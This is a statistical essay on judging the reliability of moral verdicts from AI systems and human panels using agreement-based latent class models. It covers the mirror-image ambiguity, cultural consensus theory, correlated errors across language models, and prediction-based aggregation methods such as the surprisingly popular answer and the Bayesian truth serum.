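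The hospital could copy this design by having the AI and the panel both judge a set of routine requests and a set of cases that had led to complaints. If wrongs are more common in the second set, the administrator could estimate both judges' error rates, but she would have to assume that each judge's rates are the same in both sets. That assumption may not hold. Walter and Irwig describe a study of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis whose author thought that where the disease is more common, infections are also heavier and a test misses fewer of them. Wrongs that lead to complaints may likewise be more blatant, and so easier to spot, than wrongs among routine requests.

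### The mirror-image solution

The calculation for the AI, the physician and the chaplain left out the negative square root. The square of the AI's e is 0.64, so e could be 0.8 or −0.8. Taking the negative root makes all three values of e negative and gives reliabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which produce exactly the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The full model has the same ambiguity. Swapping "wrong" and "permissible" in the inferred answers, and adjusting the base rates and confusion matrices to match, gives a new solution that fits the data exactly as well as the old one. Adding more questions or judges doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

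In medicine, prior knowledge usually determines which solution to choose. Hui and Walter suggest assuming that the established test does better than chance, which is reasonable if the test has any practical value. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which studies AI systems that grade other AI systems' work, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. Starting the loop from majority votes, or from the expectation that raters are right 60% of the time, normally leads to the same solution, but makes it harder to see that a choice was made.

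On moral questions, assuming that people mostly do better than chance is itself a moral judgment. Three slaveholders in 1800, asked a list of questions about slavery, might mostly approve of whipping people and of selling children away from their parents, and mostly condemn teaching an enslaved person to read and hiding a fugitive. Pairs of them might agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time. An analyst who made that assumption would report reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while nearly everyone today would say 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The slaveholders' answers fit both sets of figures equally well, so the analyst can choose between them only by already having a view about slavery.

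The wrong choice overrates the slaveholders and, worse, underrates people who are usually right. Suppose an abolitionist who is right 90% of the time answers the same questions. She will agree with the first slaveholder on only 18% of them, so the analyst will give her a reliability of 0.1 and a negative weight, and count each of her condemnations as evidence that the act was permissible.

To avoid this, the analyst need only know that one of the judges beats chance on these questions. The agreement rates then determine which side of chance everyone else is on. This assumption seems safe for everyday matters such as broken promises. Lohmar doubted that ordinary people are so biased that they are wrong more often than right, and someone who thought otherwise would have little reason to consult any judge. But critics of factory farming think that most people are badly mistaken about what we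 may do to animals. An analyst who assumes that most people's verdicts about animals beat chance has rejected much of the critics' case before looking at the data. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies" if too many judges reliably give the wrong answer.

Even if the right solution is chosen, the inferred answers may not be moral truths. Pullin and colleagues describe their goal as estimating each item's true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". The model finds whatever hidden division of the questions best accounts for the agreement among the judges. For moral verdicts, that division might follow moral truth, a religious teaching that the judges share, or their profession's guidelines.

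### When the key is what a group shares

Anthropologists have a version of this problem in which the shared answers are what they want to find. A visitor to a community doesn't know its beliefs, or which of its members know them best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) sets out a method for estimating both, called cultural consensus theory. It assumes that one answer key applies to everyone in the group, that people answer independently given the key, and that each person has the same competence on every question. A person knows the answer with probability D, their competence, and otherwise guesses. On a yes/no question a guess is right half the time, so p = D + (1 − D)/2, which gives D = 2p − 1. This is the same quantity as e above, so the agreement formula is also the same. For questions with L possible answers, if two people agree at a rate of M, the product of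 their competences is (L × M − 1)/(L − 1).

Romney and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. They gave 41 students a general-knowledge quiz of 40 true/false items and estimated each student's competence from agreement alone. The estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. Weighting the students' answers by estimated competence then recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers. The method missed only the false statement that the actor Burton played Spartacus, which most of the students accepted. With only four students, two strong and two weak, the method still recovered 37 answers.

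These results are good evidence that agreement can reveal who knows more about trivia. But in a quiz, unlike in a moral dispute, people who know a fact give the same answer, while people who don't tend to scatter their guesses. When a mistake was popular, as on the Spartacus item, no weighting of the students corrected it, and it could be identified only with the quiz's answer key.

The theory includes a check that a group has a single answer key. If it does, one underlying factor, each person's competence, should explain nearly all the agreement between pairs of people. Factor analysis can test this. The first factor should be several times as large as the second, and everyone should have a positive score on it. In the quiz, the first factor was about five times as large as the second.

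In data from Guatemala, one question passed the check and another failed it. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and noncontagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%. Average competence was 0.82, and the method classified every disease with near certainty. The other question was whether each disease needs "hot" or "cold" medicine, a distinction many writers had treated as a shared belief in Latin America. There the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative scores on the first. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people had no common answer key for that question.

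An answer key can pass the check and still be wrong. All 24 people classed gastritis as noncontagious, though a common cause is *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that can spread from person to person. By the theory's standard this wasn't an error, because the aim was to find out what the community believed.

For moral verdicts, this corresponds to the third standard in the earlier table, the settled view of a named community or panel. By that standard the mirror-image problem largely disappears, since a community can hardly be wrong most of the time about its own view. According to Romney and colleagues, the method needs only nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 to classify at least 95% of yes/no questions with 99% confidence. But competence here means knowing what the group thinks, so a moral reformer will get a low score however good her reasons are. *Agreement Is Not Alignment*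 (2026), which compares ethical judgments by people and language models, calls the human majority label only "a pragmatic comparison point".

Sometimes the check fails because the judges come from several groups, each with its own answer key. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) extended the theory to such cases, following a 2012 version for yes/no questions. The model assigns each person to one group and estimates a separate key for each group. More than one large factor suggests more than one key, and the analyst then tests whether the chosen number of groups reproduces the pattern in the data. Anders and colleagues contrast this with models for estimating ground truth, which combine everyone's answers into a single estimate.

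Ignoring a second group can badly distort the reliability estimates. Suppose two judges each match their community's answer key 90% of the time, and a third judge matches a different community's key equally often. If the two keys agree on 60% of questions, the first two judges will agree with each other 82% of the time, and each will agree with the third about 56% of the time. The three-judge formula then gives the first two a reliability of 0.9 and the third only 0.58. With just three judges, the formula uses all the agreement data, leaving none to test whether its assumptions hold. If the third judge is the only member of a religious minority on an ethics panel, his low score reflects how few people on the panel share his key. Adding two more people from his community could give him the high score and the first two judges the low ones.

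### An AI among the annotators

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) used a Dawid–Skene model to compare AI systems with nearly 700 people, and reported that the AI typically ranked in the top quarter. Their study measures how well people and AI recognise moral content in text, not whether anyone's moral verdicts are correct.

The texts came from three existing collections in which people had marked whether a passage expresses any of five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These categories come from Moral Foundations Theory, which is influential in psychology.

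| Source | Texts | Annotators | Annotations | Annotations per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33,686 | 23, trained | 128,454 | 3.8 |
| News extracts | 54,867 | 654, crowd-sourced | 73,001 | 1.3 |
| Reddit comments | 17,885 | 6, trained | 61,226 | 3.4 |

Skorski and Landowska asked three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, to label the same texts. All three date from 2024 or 2025, and newer systems have since overtaken them. They then fitted the Dawid–Skene model separately for each collection and each AI, treating the AI as one more annotator. They treated all base rates as equally likely at the start, and weakly assumed that annotators are right more often than wrong. For a yes/no label, this assumption is an expected accuracy of 80%, with the weight of two and a half imaginary labels. It also favours the one of the two mirror-image solutions in which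 annotators are mostly right.

Each annotator's score is a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passages with moral content that the annotator marks and the share of passages without it that the annotator leaves unmarked. For the five kinds of concern, people averaged between 62% and 76%, depending on the collection and the concern, and the three AI models scored between 72% and 91%. The models' ranks varied more than the headline result suggests. On fairness in Reddit comments, DeepSeek and Llama were at the 43rd percentile. On whether a Reddit comment had any moral content at all, each was at the 14th, which is last place in a group of six people and one AI.

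The AI models and people differed most in the kind of error they made. On average, the AI models missed 19.4% of the moral content that the fitted model inferred was there, and people missed 52.7%. Where the fitted model inferred no moral content, the AI models reported some 16.1% of the time, and people did so 10.1% of the time. Under the weight formula for lopsided judges, nearly all of the AI models' advantage comes from the passages they leave unmarked. When an AI marks a passage as moral, its label deserves a weight of ln(0.806/0.161), or 1.61, and a person's deserves 1.54. When a passage is left unmarked, the weight is 1.46 for an AI but only 0.53 for a person.

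The claim that people overlook half of the moral content is less certain. Most of the news extracts had only one human annotation. If an AI labelled every extract once, it supplied about 43% of all the labels in that collection, so its own answers strongly influenced the key used to score it. People may also have applied a stricter test of what counts as moral. Walter and Irwig note that, in general, an observer who often disagrees with the majority may be using different criteria without being less accurate. Moral content is plausibly a matter of degree, and *AGORA* (2026), a method for graded ratings, treats the Dawid–Skene model as misspecified when the underlying quality is continuous.

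Skorski and Landowska had an independent expert review a selection of posts in which the AI had found much more moral content than the annotators had. The expert sided with the AI in most cases, which is some evidence that the annotators missed things. But the selection covered only disagreements in that direction, so the review doesn't measure how often the annotators noticed something that the AI missed. Some of the examples are also debatable. In one, a commenter tells someone to report a stolen cat to the police, and Claude marked the comment as expressing authority because it appeals to the police. Whether that counts depends on how the theory defines authority.

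*The Moralization Corpus* (2025) gives mixed support to the idea that less experienced readers miss a lot. Five people with different amounts of experience on the project judged whether 150 passages contained moralizing language. The students found it in 23–24% of the passages and the experts in 38% on average, but the language models agreed more with the students than with the experts.

Even a perfect score on this kind of task would not test whether AI is more morally accurate than people. One of Skorski and Landowska's sample sentences calls marriage sacred and wants it protected from "secular corruption". An annotator is right to label it as sanctity whether the sentence is wise or bigoted, so a person with appalling values could label every text correctly. They cite an article in the outlet *Virgule* whose French title describes AI as better than humans on moral questions, but they tested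 a different claim. In the hospital, an AI with this skill could recognise that the family's letter appeals to care and loyalty, but the administrator would still have to determine whether those appeals justify keeping the diagnosis from the patient.

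## How shared errors distort the estimates

Agreement data can rank judges in the wrong order when some of them make the same mistakes. Suppose the hospital gives a long list of yes/no moral questions to two AI systems and a nurse. Each AI answers 70% correctly, and the nurse answers 90% correctly. The AIs share many mistakes, so they agree with each other on 90% of the questions. The nurse's errors are unrelated to theirs, and she agrees with each AI on 66%.

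The administrator sees only the agreement rates and puts them into the three-judge formula, with e = 2p − 1 as before. The product of the two AIs' e values is 0.8, and the product for the nurse and either AI is 0.32.

- Each AI: e² = 0.8 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 0.8, so e is 0.89 and the estimated reliability is 95%.
- The nurse: e² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.128, so e is 0.36 and the estimated reliability is 68%.

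These estimates give each AI a weight of 2.89 and the nurse a weight of 0.75. On 29% of the questions, the two AIs agree with each other and disagree with the nurse. The administrator will then think the odds are about 150 to 1 in the AIs' favour, although the nurse is right in 78% of these cases. Overall, the weighted vote is right 74% of the time, which is no better than a simple majority vote and much worse than asking the nurse alone.

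### How shared error passes for skill

If the two AIs erred independently, they would both be right on 49% of the questions and both wrong on 9%, so they would agree on only 58%. Because they share errors, they are both right on 65% and both wrong on 25%. The formula can't represent shared errors because it assumes conditional independence, under which two judges can agree more often than chance only if both track the correct answer. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) describes the same inference for medical tests. If two tests are strongly associated, the model implies that "it must be because they are both accurately reflecting" the disease.

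This guarantees both AIs high scores, whatever the nurse answers. Their e values have a product of 0.8 and neither can exceed 1, so neither can be below 0.8. The formula therefore estimates that each AI is right at least 90% of the time. Because the nurse agrees with them on only 66% of the questions, it rates the nurse as mediocre. In effect, the formula uses the AIs' shared answers as the answer key for grading the nurse.

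Much less overlap would also put the AIs ahead. With these reliabilities, they outrank the nurse as soon as they agree with each other on more than 66% of the questions. That takes an error correlation of only about 0.19, on a scale where 0 means that the errors are independent and 1 means that the AIs always err on the same questions. (In the example, the correlation is 0.76.)

The formula would be just as unfair to an AI if the other two judges were nurses who had been taught the same mistake. Comparing AI and people by agreement therefore favours whichever side shares more errors. A developer could raise its system's score by entering several versions of it as separate judges. Skorski and Landowska avoided this particular problem in their study of moral content in text by adding only one AI at a time to the human annotators.

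### Checks against known answers

Medical researchers have sometimes been able to compare the model's estimates with the truth. Pepe and Janes reanalysed data from three tests for hearing impairment, given to 666 people whose true condition was known from a more accurate assessment. They first fitted the model without the results of that assessment.

| | False alarms, estimated | False alarms, true | Cases missed, estimated | Cases missed, true |
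|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Test 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| Test 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

The model underestimated every error rate, and its probabilities for individual people were also far off. The largest error was for people who tested positive on tests 1 and 3 but negative on test 2. The model gave them an 86% probability of impairment, but only 37% were impaired. Even when all three tests were positive and the model gave a 99% probability, only 63% of those 207 people were impaired. When all three were negative, it gave less than 1%, but 23% were impaired. The model also estimated that 54% of the whole group were impaired, but the true figure was 42%. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found that dependent errors most commonly have this effect when fewer than half of the cases are positive.

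Using the estimated rates, a positive result on test 1 would get a weight of 1.87. It deserves 0.50.

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, discusses a second dataset, from a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three ways. The model estimated that the question about ever getting a D or an F missed 2.1% of the people who had got one, but the registrar's records showed that it missed 26.2%. The three answers probably share errors because someone who has forgotten a bad grade, or is embarrassed by it, is likely to deny it every time.

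Spencer explains why such estimates tend to be too low, building on a 1988 result by John Uebersax. He distinguishes the true class from the hidden class that the model finds. In a criminal trial, for instance, the true class might be "guilty" and the hidden class "looks guilty on the evidence". A convincing false witness puts an innocent defendant in the second class but not the first. Uebersax's result needs two conditions:

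- Each judge tracks the hidden class at least as well as chance.
- Once the hidden class is fixed, the true class makes no further difference to the verdicts.

If both hold, the true error rates are at least as high as the estimated ones. Suppose juries convict 5% of defendants who look innocent and 90% of those who look guilty. The model will estimate a wrongful conviction rate of 5%. But if 20% of innocent defendants look guilty, the true rate is the weighted average, 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90%, or 22%. This average can't be below 5%, because juries convict defendants who look guilty more often than those who look innocent.

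In moral cases, the hidden class might be "sounds cruel" or "breaks the professional code". If every judge on a panel responds only to that feature, the model will measure how well they detect it, and their moral error rates will be higher than the estimates.

Under these conditions, the estimated order of the judges can still be right. A judge's gap is the rate at which the judge condemns wrong acts minus the rate at which the judge condemns permissible ones. Uebersax's conditions imply that replacing the hidden class with the true class multiplies every judge's gap by the same factor. The real data fit this surprisingly well. The estimated gaps for the three hearing tests were 71, 63 and 59 percentage points, and the true gaps were 26, 27 and 21. For the three survey questions, the estimates were 95, 54 and 96, and the true gaps were 71, 39 and 72. The estimated gaps were much too large,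 but they correctly showed which test and which question were weakest.

The nurse's case is different because she violates the second condition. Her verdict depends on the correct answer even when the AIs' shared answer is fixed. The model estimates her error rate at 32% when it is really 10%. Similarly, in Torrance's simulations, when two observers' errors were linked, those two looked more accurate than they were and the third looked less accurate. A moral reformer who sees past an appearance that misleads everyone else would also look less accurate than they are.

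### Judges, juries and unobservable guilt

Trials resemble moral questions more closely than hearing tests do, because usually nobody can find out afterwards whether the defendant was guilty. Even what counts as a correct verdict is debatable. If a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution failed to prove it, "not guilty" is legally correct but factually wrong.

In a study of more than 3,500 American jury trials in the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the presiding judges how they would have decided. Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair later applied Hui and Walter's two-population method to 411 of the trials, using burglary and car theft as the two populations. They estimated that juries acquitted 19.2% of guilty defendants and convicted 0.9% of those who were not guilty, and that judges would have acquitted 1.2% and convicted none. The last figure has a standard error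 of 40 percentage points, so it is almost uninformative. Spencer also doubts the model's assumptions, because cases differ in the strength of their evidence and agreement between judges and juries depends on their demographics.

Spencer's own analysis covered 271 trials from 2000–01 and included ratings of how strong the evidence was. He estimated that juries convicted 25% of the defendants they should have acquitted, and that judges would have convicted 37%. The trials were not a random sample, and he warns against generalising from them. Shared errors could also make these estimates too low. He concludes that the jury figure is, for practical purposes, optimistic. He can't tell whether the figure for judges is too high or too low, because including other information about the cases, such as the evidence ratings, can reverse the usual bias. In an extreme example he constructs, the model's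 estimate of the false-alarm rate is nearly 100% when the true rate is about 50%.

The administrator can't correct for this by lowering every estimate by a fixed amount, because the size of the correction depends on how far the hidden class departs from the truth, which she can't observe.

### Why a good fit proves little

With only three judges, the nurse's agreement rates fit the false account, in which the AIs are excellent and independent, exactly as well as the true one. Even with a few more judges, shared error can go unnoticed. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) examines models that allow for dependent errors in different ways. With few tests, standard comparisons may not distinguish these models, yet choosing the wrong one can bias the estimated error rates. Pepe and Janes report that when Albert and Dodd fitted several such models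 to the same data, the estimates of test performance varied widely, and they conclude that "one cannot endorse the results of latent class analysis as being scientific".

That seems too harsh as a general verdict, given how well the model ranked the survey questions, but it is a fair warning against quoting a reliability of 95% to anyone who has to act on it.

Researchers often check the independence assumption with a goodness-of-fit test, which compares the observed patterns of answers with those the model predicts. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) simulated data with dependent errors, using scenarios based on three real studies. At sample sizes typical of diagnostic research, the tests lacked the power to detect violations large enough to matter. A hospital with a few hundred moral cases would have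 the same difficulty, so its administrator could conclude little from a passed test.

Sometimes judges share errors because the questions fall into more classes than the model allows. Schofield, Maze and colleagues (2021) studied this problem using rapid tests for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, in Tanzania. They fitted a model with two classes, infected and uninfected, to situations with more hidden classes. The mismatch was too small for routine fit tests to detect, but it biased the estimates substantially.

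Moral questions could easily include a class like this. Some families ask a doctor to withhold a diagnosis because the patient has said she doesn't want to know. Suppose her wish makes the deception permissible, but most judges react to it as they would to any other lie. A two-class model will probably group these cases with the wrong acts. It will then score the judges who condemn them as correct, and the judge who noticed what the patient had said as mistaken.

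### Nine AI judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much AI judges' errors overlap. The panel was nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since overtaken. The task was language inference, not ethics. Each model read two sentences and answered whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, Kohli used the majority answer of 100 human annotators as the key.

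The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. To turn this into a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If k judges' errors all have the same variance and each pair has correlation r, averaging the judges divides the variance by k/(1 + (k − 1)r). Averaging n independent judges divides it by n. So the panel is worth about as much as this number of independent votes:

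effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli's panel of nine judges, with a correlation of 0.39, is worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The hospital's two AIs, with a correlation of 0.76, are worth about 1.1 votes.

The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation that kept each model's error rates but made the errors independent, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Kohli's simulation also allowed for differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, but these explained only 7% of the 22-point gap, or about 14% with a finer measure.

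Unanimity was also much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

Reweighting the judges hardly helped. The Dawid–Skene model scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. Kohli also tried weighting each judge by its accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers. Across this task and three others, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap. A third method, which chose weights from the correlations between errors, closed 21% of the gap on one task but did worse than a majority vote on another.

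The figure of 2.2 doesn't carry over directly to moral questions. Correlations might be lower in ethics, where developers train their models to behave in different ways, or higher, because the models learned similar lessons about what not to approve of. But a correlation of 0.39 between the two AIs' errors would be more than enough to distort the hospital's comparison, because the formula would then put each AI at 85% and the nurse at 73%.

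Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This comparison favours people because the answer key is what most of the human annotators answered, so a mistake that most of them make counts as correct, and a model that avoids it is marked wrong. In another task, which was to choose the better of two chatbot replies, the key was not a poll of annotators. The models still had only about 2.0 effective votes, so the human key can't fully explain why their errors overlap.

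### Where shared moral errors come from

AI systems from different companies learn from much the same material. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* lists overlapping training text, similar human feedback, internet writing norms and similar safety policies among the reasons several models may agree and be wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than 350 models made the same errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

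Yes/no moral questions have only one wrong answer, so the overlap there depends entirely on whether the models err on the same questions. Kim and colleagues' result about accuracy is still a problem for the hospital, because it suggests that the best AI advisers may also be the least independent of one another.

Studies of moral judgment show tendencies that many models share. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models favored care and fairness over authority, loyalty and sanctity more strongly than the Americans did, and each developer's larger models were further from the human results. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that ten values made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned when justifying their verdicts, compared with 35.2% for people. *EvalMORAAL*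 (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT models leaned towards the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

The models may be right to give care and fairness more weight than the American sample did. But if they are wrong, they will be wrong on the same questions, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

Models can also turn a divided human opinion into a nearly unanimous one. The Moral Machine experiment asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models' preferences resemble the combined human ones but are much more extreme, almost deterministic where people's are graded. If 60% of people favour one answer and every model learns to give it nearly every time, nine models will agree on it. The administrator would then have nine matching answers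 that reflect only a narrow majority, and all nine would be wrong if the other 40% of people are right.

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) finds that gender bias differs a great deal from one model to another. Errors that differ between models can partly cancel when someone combines several models' verdicts.

People share errors because they share a culture, a religion or training. The three slaveholders in the earlier example learned their views from the same society. On a hospital ethics panel, five clinicians who studied the same guidelines may all overlook the same consideration. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, and every pair has an error correlation of 0.39, the formula estimates each judge's accuracy at 85%. Every pair agrees equally often, so the agreement rates would give the administrator no reason for suspicion.

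People and AI systems also share errors, since AI systems learn from human writing and feedback. An AI that has absorbed a society's prejudice will agree with most members of that society, and the estimation model will raise both its reliability score and theirs. If an AI trained mostly on twentieth-century English text agrees with a panel of English-speaking doctors, its agreement is much weaker evidence that the panel is right than agreement from someone reasoning from an unrelated tradition.

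### What each remedy has to assume

One response is to build the shared errors into the model. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, do this for AI systems that grade other systems' answers. They assume that a grader's scores reflect the true quality of an answer together with other hidden factors, such as a liking for long answers, that influence several graders at once. Their method has three main steps:

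1. Measure how strongly each pair of graders' scores is associated once the other graders' scores are held constant.
2. Separate direct links between particular graders from the effects of a few hidden factors that influence many of them.
3. Decide which hidden factor is quality, and weight the graders by how strongly their scores reflect it.

Across 12 benchmarks, CARE reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining the scores. Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as simpler ones when most of the panel shares the same errors, but did not test CARE.

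Step 3 is the difficult one for moral verdicts. By default, CARE assumes that the factor with the strongest shared influence is quality, because Zhao and colleagues expect other factors to be weaker or to affect only some of the graders. This is plausible when the graders are checking homework, but on the slaveholders' questionnaire the strongest shared influence would be their attitude to slavery. Zhao and colleagues suggest two alternatives when the default may fail. One is to pick the factor that influences all graders about equally, but a common culture does that too. The other is to use a small set of items that people have already rated. For the hospital, these would be moral questions whose answers it is willing to treat as known.

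Simpler models of dependence also need outside information. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends that researchers ideally specify in advance which tests have dependent errors, based on knowledge of how the tests work. For example, they might specify this for two blood tests that detect the same substance. The administrator could likewise treat errors as dependent for two AI systems built on the same base model, or two panel members who trained under the same ethicist, but she would miss any dependence she had no reason to suspect. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

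Grouping related judges is easier. If the administrator counts the two AIs as one judge, she has only two judges, too few for the formula, so she needs to recruit a third. Suppose she adds an independent chaplain who is right 80% of the time. The agreement rates become 66% for the AI and the nurse, 62% for the AI and the chaplain, and 74% for the nurse and the chaplain. The formula then gives the correct reliabilities of 70% for the AI, 90% for the nurse and 80% for the chaplain.

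This assumes that the administrator has grouped the judges correctly. Company names are a poor guide. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number of votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The administrator also can't simply group the judges who agree most often, because two excellent judges also agree often, and merging them would throw away good evidence. To distinguish shared errors from shared accuracy, she has to know whether the answers the judges agree on are correct.

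She could also look for judges who differ more from one another. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation to 0.20 would raise a nine-judge panel from 2.2 effective votes to 3.5 and close roughly half of the shortfall. Rewording the question had almost no effect on the models' overlap, and asking them to reason step by step increased it. Kohli leaves open whether specialised models, different designs or mixed panels of people and AI would do better.

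For moral questions, the obvious judges to recruit are people from different religious, political and professional backgrounds. Their errors probably overlap less than those of nine chatbots, but background is only a proxy for independent errors. A Catholic bishop and a secular surgeon may disagree about abortion and share the same blind spot about prisoners. Very different judges may also apply different standards of correctness, in which case there is no single answer key for the model to recover. And a judge can differ from the others because she is usually wrong, so an administrator who selects for disagreement alone will recruit such judges as readily as reformers.

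When correct answers are available, they can be used to learn how to combine judges whose errors overlap. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected 15 language models' probability estimates for questions from a prediction market. He fitted weights on 160 questions with known outcomes, then tested them on 94 resolved after all the models' training data ended. The weighted combination was more accurate than any single model and than the average or median of all 15. Logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, did about as well as a neural network. Logistic regression fits all the weights together, so it can give little weight to a model whose estimates mostly duplicate the others'. The hospital could use the same procedure if it had a similar number of moral questions with answers that both the AI's defenders and the panel's defenders accepted.

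## Asking judges to predict what others will say

The hospital has no set of moral questions whose answers both sides accept, but its administrator can ask each judge for a verdict and a prediction of how the other judges will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed choosing the answer that gets more votes than the judges, on average, predicted. They call this the surprisingly popular answer, and it can be one that most of the judges reject.

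The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it as a large, historically important city in that state. A minority say no, probably because they know that the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, and people who say no expect to be outvoted because they can see why someone who had never heard of Harrisburg would say yes. Both groups therefore predict a larger share of yes votes than there is, which makes "no" surprisingly popular. When the question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, people predict too few yes votes, so the rule keeps the majority's answer, which is correct.

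### Two possible worlds

Prelec and colleagues explain the rule by imagining two possible worlds. In the actual world, Philadelphia is not the capital, but 60% of people say it is. In the other world it is the capital, and 90% say so. Suppose everyone knows both percentages but not which world they live in. Each person's prediction will fall between 60% and 90%, depending on how likely they think each world is. The average prediction will be above 60%, so yes will get fewer votes than predicted.

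The same reasoning works for any yes/no question. Let q be the probability that a judge gives to the correct answer, a the share of votes that this answer actually gets, and c the share it would have got if it had been incorrect. The judge's prediction is:

predicted share = q × a + (1 − q) × c

People who vote for an answer think it more likely to be correct than other people do, and Bayes' rule then implies that an answer gets more votes when it is correct than when it isn't. So a is greater than c, and no judge predicts more than a. Unless every judge is certain of the correct answer, the average prediction for it will be too low.

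Votes and confidence ratings can't do the same job. Prelec and colleagues prove this with idealised versions of the two questions, in which everyone reasons perfectly:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes voters' prediction of the yes share | 86% | 50% |
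| No voters' prediction of the yes share | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence ratings but different correct answers, so a method that uses only votes and confidence must get one of them wrong. The predictions differ because people start with different background knowledge. In the Philadelphia case, 95% would say yes if the claim were true and 67% would say yes if it were false. In the Columbia case, the figures are 67% and 17%.

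The proof that the rule finds the correct answer to a yes/no question depends on several conditions:

- The judges start from the same beliefs, and know how often each kind of evidence would turn up in each world.
- Each judge's evidence is independent of the others' once the correct answer is fixed, and all judges are equally likely to receive each kind of evidence.
- Every judge updates by Bayes' rule and votes for an answer when its probability passes a common cutoff, such as 50%.
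- There are unlimited judges, and they don't all vote for the correct answer.

Real people won't meet these conditions exactly, but some departures do little harm. If judges make predictions only for the world they think they live in, the rule still works. Judges who find prediction too hard and guess 50% pull the result towards an ordinary majority vote. A more serious problem is that the evidence available to the whole group may be misleading. Prelec and colleagues accept that the rule will then select the answer that best fits this evidence, even if that answer is false.

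Questions with three or more answers need a different formula, because more than one answer can get more votes than predicted. That formula requires people who vote for an answer to give it a higher probability than anyone else does. Suppose the options are "required", "permissible" and "wrong", and the correct answer is "required". People who vote for "required" give it a probability of 40%. People who vote for "permissible" give that answer 55% but still give "required" 45%. The formula selects the answer whose voters gave the correct answer the highest probability, so it wrongly selects "permissible".

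### From predictions to a score for each judge

Dražen Prelec had used the same idea in 2004 to score individuals, in a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person's score has two parts. The information score rewards an answer for being more common than people predicted:

information score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, which multiplies n predictions together and takes the nth root.

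Suppose the hospital asks 200 staff whether it is wrong to withhold a terminal diagnosis at a family's request. Everyone predicts that 20% will call the practice wrong, but 35% do. Each person who answered "wrong" scores ln(0.35/0.20), or 0.56, and each person who answered "permissible" scores ln(0.65/0.80), or −0.21.

The other part of the score rewards accurate predictions. It multiplies each answer's actual share by ln(predicted share / actual share) and adds up the results. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other scores less. Here everyone gets 0.35 × ln(0.20/0.35) + 0.65 × ln(0.80/0.65), or −0.06. If the two parts count equally, those who condemned the practice get 0.50 in total and the others get −0.27.

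Prelec designed these scores to determine how much people are paid. Under assumptions like those above, a person maximises her expected payment by answering honestly, as long as everyone else does too.

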